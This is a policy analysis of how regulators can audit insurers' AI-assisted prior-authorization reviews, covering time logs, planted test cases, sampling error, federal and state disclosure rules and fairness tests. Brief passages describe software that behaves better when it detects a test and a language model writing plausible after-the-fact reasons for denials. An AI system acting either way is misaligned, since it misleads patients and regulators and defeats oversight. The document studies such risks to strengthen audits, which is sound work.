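The insurer's time logs are the easiest place to start. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a log full of such entries is close to proof that the reviewer didn't read the files. Longer times don't prove that she did, because she can leave a file open while she answers email. She can also spend a normal amount of time on a case and still follow bad advice. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, and wrong suggestions still misled them. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. If a physician closes 900 cases in one second each and spends 100 minutes on each of 100 others, her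 average is about ten minutes. The examiner should therefore ask for the time spent on every case and a record of which documents the reviewer opened.

Disagreement rates show how often each reviewer rejects the software's recommendation. If an insurer assigns cases at random and most of its physicians reverse 8 percent of recommended denials, one who reverses 0.1 percent deserves a closer look. But a low rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is missing most of the mistakes. A reviewer who catches a fifth of the mistakes when 13 percent of recommendations are wrong disagrees in 2.6 percent of cases, and so does one who catches 87 percent of them when only 3 percent are wrong. Green also warns against treating overrides as proof that oversight works, since people often override algorithms that are right. The caseworkers' rate of agreement with the chatbot hardly changed with its quality,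 which suggests that it reflected their habits more than their judgment.

An insurer could game this measure by setting a quota. Reviewers told to reverse 5 percent of recommended denials could approve the cheapest requests and uphold the more expensive denials. An examiner can check for this by comparing the cost and type of care in the reversed cases with those in the upheld cases.

Planted test cases more directly measure d, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. The examiner puts a file with a known wrong recommendation into a reviewer's queue and sees whether she catches it, much as the researchers in Pakistan did with their altered ChatGPT advice. The examiner needs a fair number of these files to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted mistakes, the estimate of d is 20 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33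 percent. Testing every physician separately would take thousands of files at a large insurer, so it is more practical to pool results across physicians.

This method works only if reviewers can't recognize the planted files. An invented patient may have a suspiciously tidy record, and an insurer that knows the test dates can warn its staff or lighten their workload that week. The examiner may also plant mistakes that are too obvious, which makes reviewers look better than they are. To reduce these problems, the examiner can adapt real denials that patients later overturned, change the identifying details and spread the files over several months. The insurer's system must also stop each planted case before a notice goes out.

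In a blind second review, independent clinicians decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Reviewing 200 cases at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. If the sample contained only denials, the second reviewers would know what the insurer had decided, so the examiner should mix in some approvals. Clinicians disagree about borderline cases, so a different decision does not prove that the first reviewer was careless. The examiner could have two clinicians decide each case and count a denial as wrong only if both would have approved the care, although this would miss some real mistakes. The second reviewers need the original notes, because the same machine-written summary could lead them to repeat the first reviewer's error. They should not work for the insurer, which could choose people who rarely disagree with it.

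To measure how many of the software's mistakes clinicians catch, the examiner has to sample from every denial the software recommended, including those the clinicians reversed. Suppose the examiner samples only the denials the insurer issued, and the second reviewers find that 2 percent were wrong. The software may have been wrong 2 percent of the time while the clinicians caught nothing, or it may have been wrong 13 percent of the time while the clinicians caught about 86 percent of its mistakes. If the insurer deletes each recommendation once a clinician has decided the case, the examiner cannot draw the sample needed to tell which happened.

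## Requiring deadlines, reasons and published figures

An examiner's audit comes months after a denial, too late to help the patient. Patients and their doctors need an answer within days and a reason they can act on. People choosing a plan also need to know how often an insurer denies care. The main federal rule on these matters is CMS's Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule (CMS-0057-F), issued in January 2024. It governs how fast insurers answer, what they tell doctors, which figures they publish and how requests travel between computers, but it does not restrict insurers' use of AI.

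### What the federal rule requires

According to a CMS fact sheet (2024), the rule covers Medicare Advantage insurers, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) and insurers that sell policies on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. McDermott+'s *Prior Authorization Final Rule Summary* (2024) notes that it does not apply to employer plans or traditional Medicare. Workers in self-funded plans therefore get neither these protections nor those in state law. The rule also does not cover drugs.

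Since January 2026, most of these payers have had 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven calendar days to decide any other. Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care plans previously had 14 days for ordinary requests, and Medicaid programs that pay providers directly had no federal limit. HealthCare.gov plans still have 15 days for ordinary requests.

Outside the marketplace, a payer can extend its deadline by up to 14 days in certain circumstances, according to CMS's guidance *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting* (updated July 2026). An ordinary request can therefore take 21 days. The National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization and Medicaid* (2025) explains that in Medicaid an extension needs a justification, such as a missing document, and that the payer must tell the patient why it is waiting and how to appeal.

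The eCFR's *§ 431.80 Prior authorization requirements* also requires payers to give the provider "a specific reason for the denial," whether the request came by fax, phone or computer. In the text published with the rule, CMS said a specific reason could include the plan provision behind the denial, the coverage criteria or an explanation of how the documents were inadequate. A code alone is not enough, and the provider must be able to tell whether to appeal, send more documents or look for another treatment. Some commenters wanted CMS to also require the patient-specific evidence for each denial, but the agency kept the shorter wording.

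Another commenter asked CMS to make payers disclose, with each decision, whether a computer made it automatically, whether AI or another algorithm played a part, and the name and credentials of any employee involved. CMS replied that how payers reach decisions was "out of scope," although a payer that uses AI must still give a specific reason. An insurer whose software denied every request within a minute and gave a specific reason each time could fully comply with this rule. It might well violate others, such as the Medicare Advantage requirement that a health professional review medical-necessity denials, which the 2024 rule leaves in force.

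### One request through the new interface

By January 1, 2027, most covered payers must also run four data interfaces, or APIs, which let one organization's software query another's directly. The first gives patients access to their own records, including their prior authorizations. The second gives their doctors similar access, and the third passes up to five years of records to a new insurer if the patient agrees. The fourth, called the Prior Authorization interface, handles the authorization requests.

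With the interface, the hospital treating the 79-year-old woman with the broken hip no longer has to guess at her plan's criteria and fax her records. Her doctor orders the nursing-facility stay in the hospital's record system, which checks with the plan's computer whether the stay needs approval. The plan's computer replies that it does and lists the required documents, perhaps a therapy evaluation and a note on her living situation. The record system gathers what it can find, a staff member checks the file, and the system submits it.

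According to CMS's *Prior Authorization API*, the plan can then approve the stay and state the date or circumstance that ends the approval, deny it with a specific reason, or ask for more information. The rule does not require an instant answer, because CMS expected clinical staff to keep reviewing complicated cases.

Few payers will have all this working on time. In *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*, Heath (2026) reports that only one in ten payers in an industry survey was completely ready in November. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC invites orgs to test electronic prior authorization*, reports that federal agencies offered payers and providers a virtual environment for testing their systems that month. Doctors and hospitals have much less to do, since they need to use the interface for only one request to satisfy the related Medicare reporting measure for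 2027.

### What insurers published by the first deadline

Covered payers had to post their 2025 figures on their websites by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from 14 large insurers, whose plans cover about 71 million people in three markets.

| Market | Ordinary requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed denials overturned (ordinary requests) | Median response, ordinary | Median response, urgent |
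|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% | 1 day | 10 hours |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% | 1 day | 19 hours |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 16% | 43% | 22 hours | 1 day |

These are the first figures that insurers across the country have had to publish in the same categories for Medicaid and HealthCare.gov plans. Denial rates differ widely between companies. In Medicaid managed care, L.A. Care denied 2 percent of ordinary requests, while Independence Health Group denied 23 percent. On HealthCare.gov, the rates ranged from 3 percent at GuideWell to 25 percent at Centene.

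The response times suggest that the new seven-day limit will change little for the typical request, which insurers already decided in about a day when most had two weeks. A shorter limit helps patients whose requests take longest, but the required figures include little information about them. Insurers must publish a mean and a median but not the share of decisions that missed the deadline. Comparing the mean with the median still gives some idea of how long the slower decisions took. In Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, a report on one Medicare Advantage contract, the median urgent decision took 6 hours and the mean was 20. Half of the decisions took 6 hours or less, so the slower half must have averaged at least 34 hours.

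Part of the apparent rise in Medicare Advantage denial rates, from 7.7 percent of all requests in 2024 to 12 percent of ordinary requests in 2025, may come from KFF's method. The rule requires insurers to publish only percentages, so without the number of requests, KFF had to weight each insurer's 2025 rate by its enrollment. This overstates the overall rate if insurers that receive fewer requests per member deny a larger share of them. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives one request per member and denies 12.8 percent, as UnitedHealth did in 2024. The other receives three per member and denies 4.2 percent, as Elevance did that year. Weighted by enrollment, the average denial rate is 8.5 percent, but the two companies together denied 254,000 of 4 million requests, or 6.4 percent.

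The rule also doesn't specify the denominator for each percentage. Select Health, which voluntarily published its counts, reversed 147 denials of ordinary requests on appeal. That is 97 percent of the 152 appeals, 6 percent of the 2,461 denials and 0.3 percent of the 42,983 requests. CMS expects insurers to divide by the number of appeals, but KFF had to leave out L.A. Care's appeal figures because the company calculated them differently.

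UnitedHealthcare reported a 95 percent approval rate for Medicare Advantage on its website, according to KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026), published in April. In August, KFF reported that UnitedHealth Group had denied 17 percent of ordinary Medicare Advantage requests. KFF does not explain the gap. The company may have pooled its contracts by number of requests, or counted requests that it approved only on appeal, but nobody outside the company can check either explanation without the counts.

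Many of the disclosures were also hard to find or use. Henry's *Medicare Advantage prior auth rule a good start, but needs refining* describes an American Medical Association (AMA) review of 15 Medicare Advantage contracts in Miami-Dade County, Florida. One plan had posted an 832-page list of billing codes with no plain-English descriptions. Others had put the data behind portals, and one warned that its own figures should "not be relied upon." Some left out whole categories of care, including post-acute services. Fifteen contracts in one county are a small sample, and the AMA campaigns against prior authorization, but KFF had similar trouble and could not find CVS's HealthCare.gov figures at all.

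CMS answered some of these complaints in its July guidance. Figures behind a password do not count as public, nor do codes alone count as a list of services. Insurers must report medians of less than a day in hours instead of rounding them to "0 days." CMS still only recommends that insurers publish counts and explain flaws in their data, and its standard template remains optional.

Even if plans complied perfectly, their published figures would not show how often they deny inpatient rehabilitation, which is what the woman with the broken hip would most want to know when choosing a plan. The figures combine every service except drugs. Suppose a plan receives 43,000 requests, including 1,000 for inpatient rehabilitation, and denies 54 percent of the rehabilitation requests, the rate the inspector general found for June 2024. Those 540 denials would add only 1.3 percentage points to the plan's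 overall denial rate. The plan could publish an overall rate of 6 percent and seem generous to someone about to need rehabilitation.

### The proposed extension to drugs

In April 2026 CMS proposed a second rule, CMS-0062-P, which would extend many of these duties to drugs and fix problems with some of the published figures. Most of the new deadlines would take effect on October 1, 2027 (CMS, 2026). HealthCare.gov plans would have 72 hours to decide ordinary drug requests and 24 hours to decide urgent ones. Medicaid plans would have 24 hours for many drugs. Both kinds of plan would have to give doctors specific reasons for drug denials, and the first public figures on drugs would follow in 2028. The proposal would also end the exception for HealthCare.gov plans by requiring them to decide ordinary non-drug requests within seven days.

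Under the proposal, insurers would have to publish counts as well as percentages, using the same denominators, and report how many requests remained denied after appeal. Adding that number to the number of denials reversed on appeal would give the total number of appeals, which the current rule lets insurers withhold. KFF notes that the proposal still would not require separate figures for each type of service.

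Comments on the proposal closed on June 15. In August, CMS adopted updated versions of the technical standards from the proposal in a hospital payment rule, according to *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* by WEDI, the industry group that ran the readiness survey. In late September, CMS still described CMS-0062-P as a proposed rule, so insurers do not yet have to meet its deadlines for drugs or publish the extra figures.

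### What states require insurers to disclose about AI

Some states have added the duty that CMS declined to consider. From January 2027, a Colorado act requires insurers and their contractors to give state agencies a written account of which review functions they use AI for, where in the process they use it, what qualifications the human reviewer has and how they keep audit records.

The second item could reveal a use of AI that no denial notice would show. For example, an insurer that schedules reviews by a software forecast uses AI at that point in the process, even if a physician makes every denial. The insurer must also state whether a person has to approve denials. The same act requires this approval for ordinary carriers' medical-necessity denials, so their answer for those must be yes. The answer will be more informative from the managed care organizations that might fall outside that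 requirement.

Colorado's act requires insurers to disclose information about AI only to the agencies, not to patients or their doctors. It also sets no schedule for updating that information when an insurer changes its software. California requires insurers to describe the use and oversight of these tools in their written review policies, which patients, providers and the public can request. This makes the information available to more people, but they have to know to ask for it.

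Alabama's requirement is narrower still. Each year, an insurer must certify that its AI does not rely on group datasets. If the certification is false, the state can cite a specific statement against the company. But an honest insurer could sign it without revealing where it uses the tool or how often the tool is wrong.

### What a patient, a doctor and a regulator can do with each disclosure

Drafters often use "transparency" for three different disclosures: that the insurer used AI, why it denied a particular request, and how its system performs across all requests. Each helps different people, so a law that requires only one will leave the people who need the others uninformed.

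Disclosing that an insurer used AI mainly helps people find out which rules and lawsuits apply to them. If each denial had included this disclosure, the patients suing Cigna would have known from the start whether PxDx had handled their claims. A general statement on an insurer's website is much less useful, because most large insurers already use AI somewhere in the business. Knowing that software was involved does not help a doctor work out whether a denial was wrong, since people also make wrong denials.

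**Why it denied this request.** Suppose the plan denies the woman's nursing-facility stay and sends her hospital this reason:

> The requested service does not meet medical-necessity criteria.

Her doctor cannot tell what was missing. He can appeal, but he has to guess which fact to dispute, and he may send 60 pages in the hope that one of them helps. The notice would probably violate the 2024 rule. Now suppose the plan writes:

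> Medicare covers this stay only for patients who need skilled nursing or therapy every day. The May 4 therapy evaluation recommends two sessions a week. If she now needs daily therapy, you can send an updated evaluation.

He can check this in a minute. If her therapist has since ordered daily sessions, he sends the new evaluation. If the plan misread the earlier one, he appeals and quotes the correct line. If the plan is right, he arranges therapy at home instead of spending a week on an appeal he would lose. Neither notice mentions AI, and mentioning it would not make the second notice more useful.

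A specific reason used to be modest evidence that someone had looked at the file, because writing one took a person some time. It no longer is, because a language model can write a fluent, detailed reason for any denial in seconds, even when the insurer had other grounds for it. If a forecast led the plan to end her stay, the software could search her notes afterward for a sentence that supports the decision. A rule can limit this by requiring the notice to cite the criterion, the document and its date, as the second example does. The doctor can then check whether the cited fact is true, although he still can't tell whether it was the real reason.

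Published figures do little for a patient who has already received a denial, but regulators can use them to change policy. In 2025 Massachusetts required insurers in its private market to submit prior authorization counts for each category of service, including drugs, and it published an analysis the next year. The state then prohibited prior authorization for many in-network services, including some for which insurers had reviewed a great many requests and approved nearly all of them, such as physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients. KFF describes this sequence, which the federal figures could not have supported because they do not separate one service from another. A 2025 Iowa law combines yearly public reporting with a duty to drop prior authorization for services that meet certain criteria.

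The federal figures do not separate decisions that involved software from those that did not. A bill called the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, which a House subcommittee passed in 2026, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. That figure would be easy to misread. If two insurers used the same software to summarize every file, one could report that technology took part in all its decisions while the other might report none. The bill would be more useful if it also defined what counts as using the technology and required plans to report denial and overturn rates separately for decisions made with and without it.

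### Whether reasons lead to appeals

Supporters of the reason requirement expected it to help doctors fight bad denials. Medicare Advantage plans already had to give patients the specific reasons for a denial in readable language, with instructions for appealing, yet patients and providers appealed only 11.5 percent of denials in 2024. Giving reasons was not enough to produce appeals in most cases, though nobody has compared these patients with similar ones who received no reasons.

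CMS's template includes a sample report in which patients appeal 5,000 of 10,000 denials. In Select Health's report, patients appealed 152 of 2,461 denials of non-urgent requests, or about 6 percent. For urgent requests they appealed 42 of 82, and the insurer reversed all 42. These are small numbers from one contract, and some of the appeals may concern denials from the year before. But the insurer presumably used similar notices for both groups, so the difference suggests that whether people appeal depends more on how urgently they need the care than on how the notice is written.

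Unlike the old duty, the new one gives the reason to the doctor's office, which knows the file and submits many of the appeals. The first figures for a full year under the new duty are due in March 2027. They may reveal little, because a payer does not have to publish its number of appeals, and a good reason can reduce appeals by prompting the doctor to send the missing note instead. A better test would follow a sample of denied patients and record how many eventually received the care and how long it took.

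Making appeals automatic may achieve more than improving the denial notice. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, which does not happen in Medicaid managed care or on HealthCare.gov. According to KFF, the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review leads Medicare Advantage plans to look harder at their denials on the first appeal. That may help explain why they reverse more of them than plans in the other two markets, but the comparison is only suggestive because the patients and services also differ.

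### How faster exchange makes denials cheaper

CMS estimated that the 2024 rule would save at least $16 billion over ten years, mostly for providers, who would spend less time on paperwork. It also expected the interface to prevent some denials, because doctors who know which documents a plan requires are less likely to leave one out. Both benefits are plausible, but insurers also save money, partly because denials become less expensive to issue.

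PxDx worked because bills already arrived as codes a computer could compare. Requests for approval before treatment have been harder to automate because someone first had to turn a faxed therapy note into usable data. The interface removes much of that step. An insurer may then find it worthwhile to require approval for more services, much as Cigna added the nerve test to its list once a denial cost almost nothing.

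Deadlines can have the same effect, because a plan that must answer within seven days has a reason to automate. If a document is missing on the last day, software can issue a denial for incomplete records as easily as it can request more time, and the rule permits either.

A standard electronic form also determines what the reviewer sees. If the form has fields for how far the patient can walk and whether she lives alone, the record system will send those two facts. It may not send the nurse's remark about an infected wound, which a person leafing through a fax might have noticed. The plan can then deny the stay on time and give a specific reason that is accurate but incomplete. A drafter can reduce this risk by requiring the interface to accept the original clinical notes along with the answers on the form.

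## Giving regulators access to the tool and its records

Insurers write their own denial notices and calculate their own published figures. To check either, a regulator needs an audit right, the legal power to inspect a tool, its records and its results. Several states now have laws or guidance on audit rights, but an insurer may not have kept the records an examiner needs.

### What the states can ask for

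A Texas act passed in 2025 lets the insurance commissioner "audit and inspect at any time" how a company uses an automated decision system for utilization review. The commissioner doesn't have to wait for a complaint. The act's exemption for administrative support applies only to its ban on automated denials, so an insurer could not refuse an inspection just by labeling a tool that suggests denials "administrative support."

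But the act does not require anyone to keep records. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* says the act "does not expressly grant any additional rulemaking authority," so a commissioner who wanted to require logs would need authority from elsewhere in Texas law. Without logs, an inspector can examine the software but may never learn what it recommended in a particular case.

From January 2027, an act of the Colorado General Assembly requires an insurer's AI system to produce and retain "documentation, audit logs, and model-governance records" that demonstrate compliance. Since the act includes a clinician requirement, the records should arguably show the clinician's approval as well as the software's output. The act doesn't specify what a log must contain or how long the insurer must keep it, so two insurers could keep very different records and both claim to comply.

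California requires insurers to assess their tools periodically and revise them to maximize accuracy and reliability, according to KFF. Colorado will require a similar review. But "accuracy" depends on the standard of comparison. If an insurer compares its tool's decisions with its own past decisions, a tool that repeats the insurer's old mistakes will score well.

Many other states rely on guidance. In 2023 the NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and by April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it. According to the bulletin, regulators may ask insurers how they or their vendors develop and use any AI system or predictive model, what outcomes it produces and how they test it. The bulletin covers every kind of state-regulated insurance and is based on existing law.

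### The NAIC's examination tool

The NAIC is writing a set of questionnaires, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to help states ask those questions. Twelve states, including California and Colorado but not Texas, began testing it in March 2026. Some have used it in planned examinations and others as a separate inquiry, according to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a collection of meeting papers. The working group aimed to adopt a final version at the NAIC's fall meeting.

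Under the draft from late August, an insurer would report how many AI systems it has in each business area, including utilization review, and describe how it governs them. For each high-risk model, it would give the version number, developer, limitations and date of the last test, and describe the data the model uses. These answers would help an examiner decide where to look, but the questionnaires don't require records of individual decisions, so the examiner couldn't tell from them whether any denial was wrong.

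The definitions also leave gaps. The insurer sets the criteria for which models are high-risk. The draft says an AI model "learns from data," which would probably exclude a fixed list of codes such as Cigna's PxDx from the detailed questions. It counts a system as directly affecting consumers if it automates a decision or suggests an answer to the person deciding. A language model that only summarizes a patient's file does neither, so an insurer might leave it out of that count even if the summary omits a fact that would have changed the reviewer's mind.

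Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that insurers have resisted the project. Regulators have so far received little proof of how insurers' controls work. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' finances, told the NAIC group that the answer he hears most consistently about oversight is that a human is "in the loop," but he had not seen much documentation. He suggested that regulators ask for an example in which a person challenged the software's result, changed it or stopped the process. That is a reasonable first question, but an insurer can choose its best example, so an examiner should also ask how often people intervene.

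Little is known about what these powers have uncovered. KFF's review of the state laws, published in May 2026, mentions no inspection under the Texas act and no results from California's accuracy reviews. Colorado's duties have not begun. States in the pilot have questioned insurers, but the NAIC's August update describes changes to the forms and reports no findings about any company. Because states will keep the answers confidential to the extent their laws allow, the public may never see such findings.

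### What a log should contain

To reconstruct a denial, an examiner needs an entry recorded when the decision was made, not just a description of the insurer's policies. The table shows what a useful entry would contain for the man with the broken hip, whose insurer refused ten more days in a nursing facility after a dermatologist approved the software's draft.

| Part of the log | In the man's case | What the examiner can check |
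|---|---|---|
| Inputs | His doctor's request and every document the software received | Whether the software had the therapy notes |
| Version | The model, instructions and settings in use that day | Whether denials changed after an update |
| Recommendation | The forecast, the summary and the draft denial | Whether the summary left out that he could not stand without help |
| Reviewer's action | The dermatologist's name, the minute she spent and the files she opened | Whether she read the therapy notes |
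| Decision | The denial and the reason in the notice | Whether the record supports the reason |
| Appeal | The result, its date and the reason for any reversal | Whether the insurer fixed the cause |

The insurer should also log approvals, including those where a clinician reversed a recommended denial, and the dates it sets for reviewing each stay.

A model's version number is not enough to identify the system that handled a case. Imsirovic described tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which AI models attempted simulated cyberattacks. Without retraining, the models performed 59 percent better when testers allowed them ten times as much computation. An insurer could likewise change its results by rewriting the instructions to a language model or giving it fewer pages to read, so the log has to record those settings too.

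If the insurer keeps the old version of the tool and the inputs, the examiner can run the case again with one fact changed. She might add a note about an infected wound and see whether the forecast changes. If it doesn't, the tool may not be using the nursing notes. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so she should repeat the test several times and compare the results with the recommendation in the log.

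*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes that organizations keep such logs for three years. If a company can't produce the version that made a decision, the law would presume in favor of the person challenging the decision. That presumption would be especially useful in Texas, where an insurer otherwise has little reason to keep evidence that could be used against it.

### Estimating wrongful denials from a sample

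Suppose an insurer issued 20,000 medical-necessity denials last year. An examiner draws 200 at random from the log and has two independent clinicians review each one blind, counting a denial as wrong only if both would have approved the care.

They find 26 wrongful denials, or 13 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share found wrong and n is the number of denials in the sample. Here the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between 8.3 and 17.7 percent. Across all 20,000 denials, that means between about 1,670 and 3,530 wrongful ones.

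A larger sample narrows the range, but the clinician time required rises quickly. The table is based on a constant rate of 13 percent and ten minutes per file for each clinician.

| Denials reviewed | Margin of error (percentage points) | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.3 | 17 hours |
| 200 | 4.7 | 67 hours |
| 800 | 2.3 | 267 hours |
| 3,200 | 1.2 | 1,067 hours |

For most purposes, 200 files are enough. Whether the error rate is 8 or 18 percent, the insurer is wrongly denying care to well over a thousand people. Judging a software update takes more files. If the examiner reviewed 200 denials from before the update and 200 from after it, and the error rate rose from 13 to 18 percent, the margin of error on that five-point rise would be about seven points, so she could not tell whether the update had made things worse.

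A small audit can also clear an insurer too easily. If clinicians find no mistakes in 50 files, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, or 1,200 wrongful denials a year.

Regulators can also use the sample to estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong, which overturn rates don't measure. Suppose patients had appealed 23 of the 200 denials, close to the national rate in Medicare Advantage, and 14 of the other 177 were wrong. The error rate among unappealed denials would be 7.9 percent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The insurer would have issued roughly 1,400 wrongful denials that nobody appealed.

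A random sample will contain few denials of any rare service. If inpatient rehabilitation accounts for 1,000 of the 20,000 denials, the examiner can expect only about ten among her 200 files. She can draw a separate sample of rehabilitation cases, but she then has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. If 30 of 100 sampled rehabilitation denials and 10 of 100 other sampled denials are wrong, pooling the files gives an error rate of 20 percent. Rehabilitation makes up only 5 percent of all denials, so the correct overall estimate is 11 percent.

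The margin of error accounts only for chance variation from random sampling, not for mistakes by the clinicians or notes missing from the file. The two-clinician rule probably makes the estimate too low, but that makes a high figure harder for the insurer to dispute.

### Testing for unequal treatment

An overall error rate can hide a higher rate for one group of patients. Washington's law requires insurers to apply AI tools "fairly and equitably," and Colorado's has similar wording, but a regulator needs a test to enforce either law.

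Comparing approval rates across groups is the simplest test of fairness, but it often misleads. Men and women, or younger and older people, may need different treatments, so an insurer can approve different shares of their requests without treating anyone unfairly. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compare error rates instead. All three work for Anterior, which makes the system they tested, so they have an interest in a good result. The system reads a patient's records and recommends either approving a request or sending it to a person, but never denying it.

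The researchers used 7,166 real cases that nurses had also reviewed, covering 27 sets of coverage guidelines. They counted any disagreement between the software and the nurse as an error, whether the software wrongly approved a request or unnecessarily sent it for further review. They then calculated the difference in error rates between two groups, with a 95 percent confidence interval. If the whole interval fell within five percentage points of zero, they concluded there was no meaningful difference.

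The error rate was 5.8 percent for women and 6.3 percent for men, and the interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points lower for women to 0.7 points higher. Results by age and by insurance type, a rough measure of income, also stayed within the limit. These conclusions held after the researchers adjusted for differences between guidelines.

Only 920 cases included the patient's race. The software made errors in 6.7 percent of cases for non-white patients and 7.3 percent for white patients, but a sample that small had only about a 51 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap. After adjustment, the interval extended beyond the five-point limit. The researchers correctly called the result inconclusive, so a regulator can't use the study to determine whether the tool treats patients of different races equally.

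The method has weaknesses that a regulator shouldn't copy. A limit of five percentage points is loose when the overall error rate is about 6 percent. Suppose clinicians identify 1,000 requests from each of two groups that met the coverage criteria, and the insurer denied 40 from the first group and 70 from the second. The difference is three percentage points, with an interval from about one to just under five, so the insurer would pass Anterior's test even though it wrongly denied 75 percent more requests from the second group.

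Combining the two kinds of error can also hide a difference between groups. If the software's errors are all mistaken approvals for one group and all needless delays for another, the groups can have the same error rate even though only one is harmed. A regulator should therefore compare groups on wrongful denials, or on needless escalations for a tool like Anterior's, separately from wrongful approvals.

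The comparison with nurses is also limited because, as the researchers acknowledge, the nurses may be biased too. KFF describes a study of algorithms that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients often had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithms greatly underestimated their needs. A test that checked only the cost predictions could have missed the problem.

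Federal policy has moved away from requiring such checks. CMS left its 2024 proposal on equitable treatment out of the final Medicare Advantage rule. Plans must still consider each patient's circumstances, but a case-by-case rule makes it hard to spot patterns across thousands of patients. Federal officials have also proposed removing AI transparency criteria for health software.

### The trade-secret objection

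A company that sells review software can object that inspection would expose what makes its product valuable. A competitor could copy the model. Doctors who learned which phrases lead to approval could add them to every request, making honest requests harder to distinguish from padded ones.

Confidentiality protections address much of the first concern. Under the NAIC's draft, examiners are to cite the laws that protect the information they collect, and Colorado's disclosures go to state agencies instead of the public. A state agency can still leak documents or have them stolen, and that risk is a reason to collect only what the examination requires.

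Most of the tests described above don't require the model's code. The examiner needs patients' files and the insurer's decisions to estimate wrongful denials, and she only has to run the tool to see how it reacts to a changed fact. Source code becomes useful when she has found a pattern and wants to know its cause. Courts have sometimes ordered its disclosure, as in a 2020 New Jersey case, cited by Stewart, that involved proprietary DNA-analysis software. But in 2016 Wisconsin's highest court upheld the use of a criminal risk score whose workings the defendant could not examine, so it is hard to predict whether a court would order disclosure.

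Coverage rules are poor candidates for secrecy anyway. Medicare Advantage plans must publish any coverage criteria they add to Medicare's. Texas now requires denial notices to describe the screening criteria and review procedures and give their source. If software applies a cutoff that decides who gets care, patients can reasonably argue that the cutoff is one of those criteria.

The insurer may not have access to its vendor's tool either, which is a more practical obstacle. Imsirovic told the NAIC group that an insurer's right to test a product and to receive notice of important updates depends on the contract, and that insurers can find these terms hard to get. A state could solve this by barring insurers from using a tool unless the contract gives both the insurer and the regulator those rights. Small insurers might welcome the requirement because they have little bargaining power.

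Stewart would also let people who received an adverse decision test the software. Each could submit up to 50 altered versions of their case and see how the score changed, without seeing the model itself. Stewart argues that 50 attempts are too few to work out how a complex system behaves, and points out that fair-housing groups have sent test applicants to landlords since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. The housing comparison is only partly reassuring, because thousands of medical practices could share what they learned about one insurer's software. Companies could also cheat by making the software behave better when it detects a test. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, with penalties for treating test cases differently.

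### Whether access to evidence changes results

Stewart's case for these rights draws on 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, or 93 percent. Those without access succeeded in one of 11. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence to check them against, and all four lost.

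The way Stewart found the cases could have produced much of the gap. Stewart took some of them from federal agencies' published enforcement actions, selecting consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings. The study counts those outcomes as successes, so this source added mostly successes. Government agencies can demand evidence and choose which cases to bring, and they had access in every resolved case. Lawyers for private clients often turn down cases they can't prove, so many failures never reach a court. Stewart acknowledges that selection almost certainly explains the association and doesn't claim that access caused the success.

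The small group of cases without access has further problems. Stewart coded every case alone. The paper's appendix lists 14 resolved cases without access, not 11, and these include disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn that the main text describes as failures despite access. Three of the other losses involved Uber and Lyft drivers whose cases were hindered by arbitration agreements, an obstacle that better evidence about the algorithm would not have removed. Six cases against online platforms also failed even though the plaintiffs had full access, because federal law shields platforms from liability.

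The study has even less evidence about health insurers. It includes the lawsuits over nH Predict and PxDx, but every case about an insurer's denials was still in progress, so none counts toward the success rates. The closest resolved examples are challenges to Medicaid algorithms in Idaho and Arkansas, where the plaintiffs had full access and succeeded.

Two successes can't show what would happen if every denied patient could see the evidence. A state could test this by having an insurer send the usual notice to every patient it denies and add the log entry for a random half of them. If the patients who were sent the log entry appealed more often and more of them eventually received care, the state would know that access to the entry was the cause.

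## A test in progress: Medicare's WISeR program

The federal government is running a large, non-randomized trial of AI-assisted review. In January 2026 CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which brought prior authorization for selected services to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model will run through 2031. Private technology companies review the requests. They earn money when Medicare does not pay for care, and the clinicians who must review every denial work for them.

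### Which services need approval, and how a request proceeds

In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), CMS said it wanted services that are prone to waste or fraud, have published coverage criteria and can be safely delayed. The list includes steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery, some knee surgery and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS postponed two procedures, which left 13 services for the first year. About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of the listed services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

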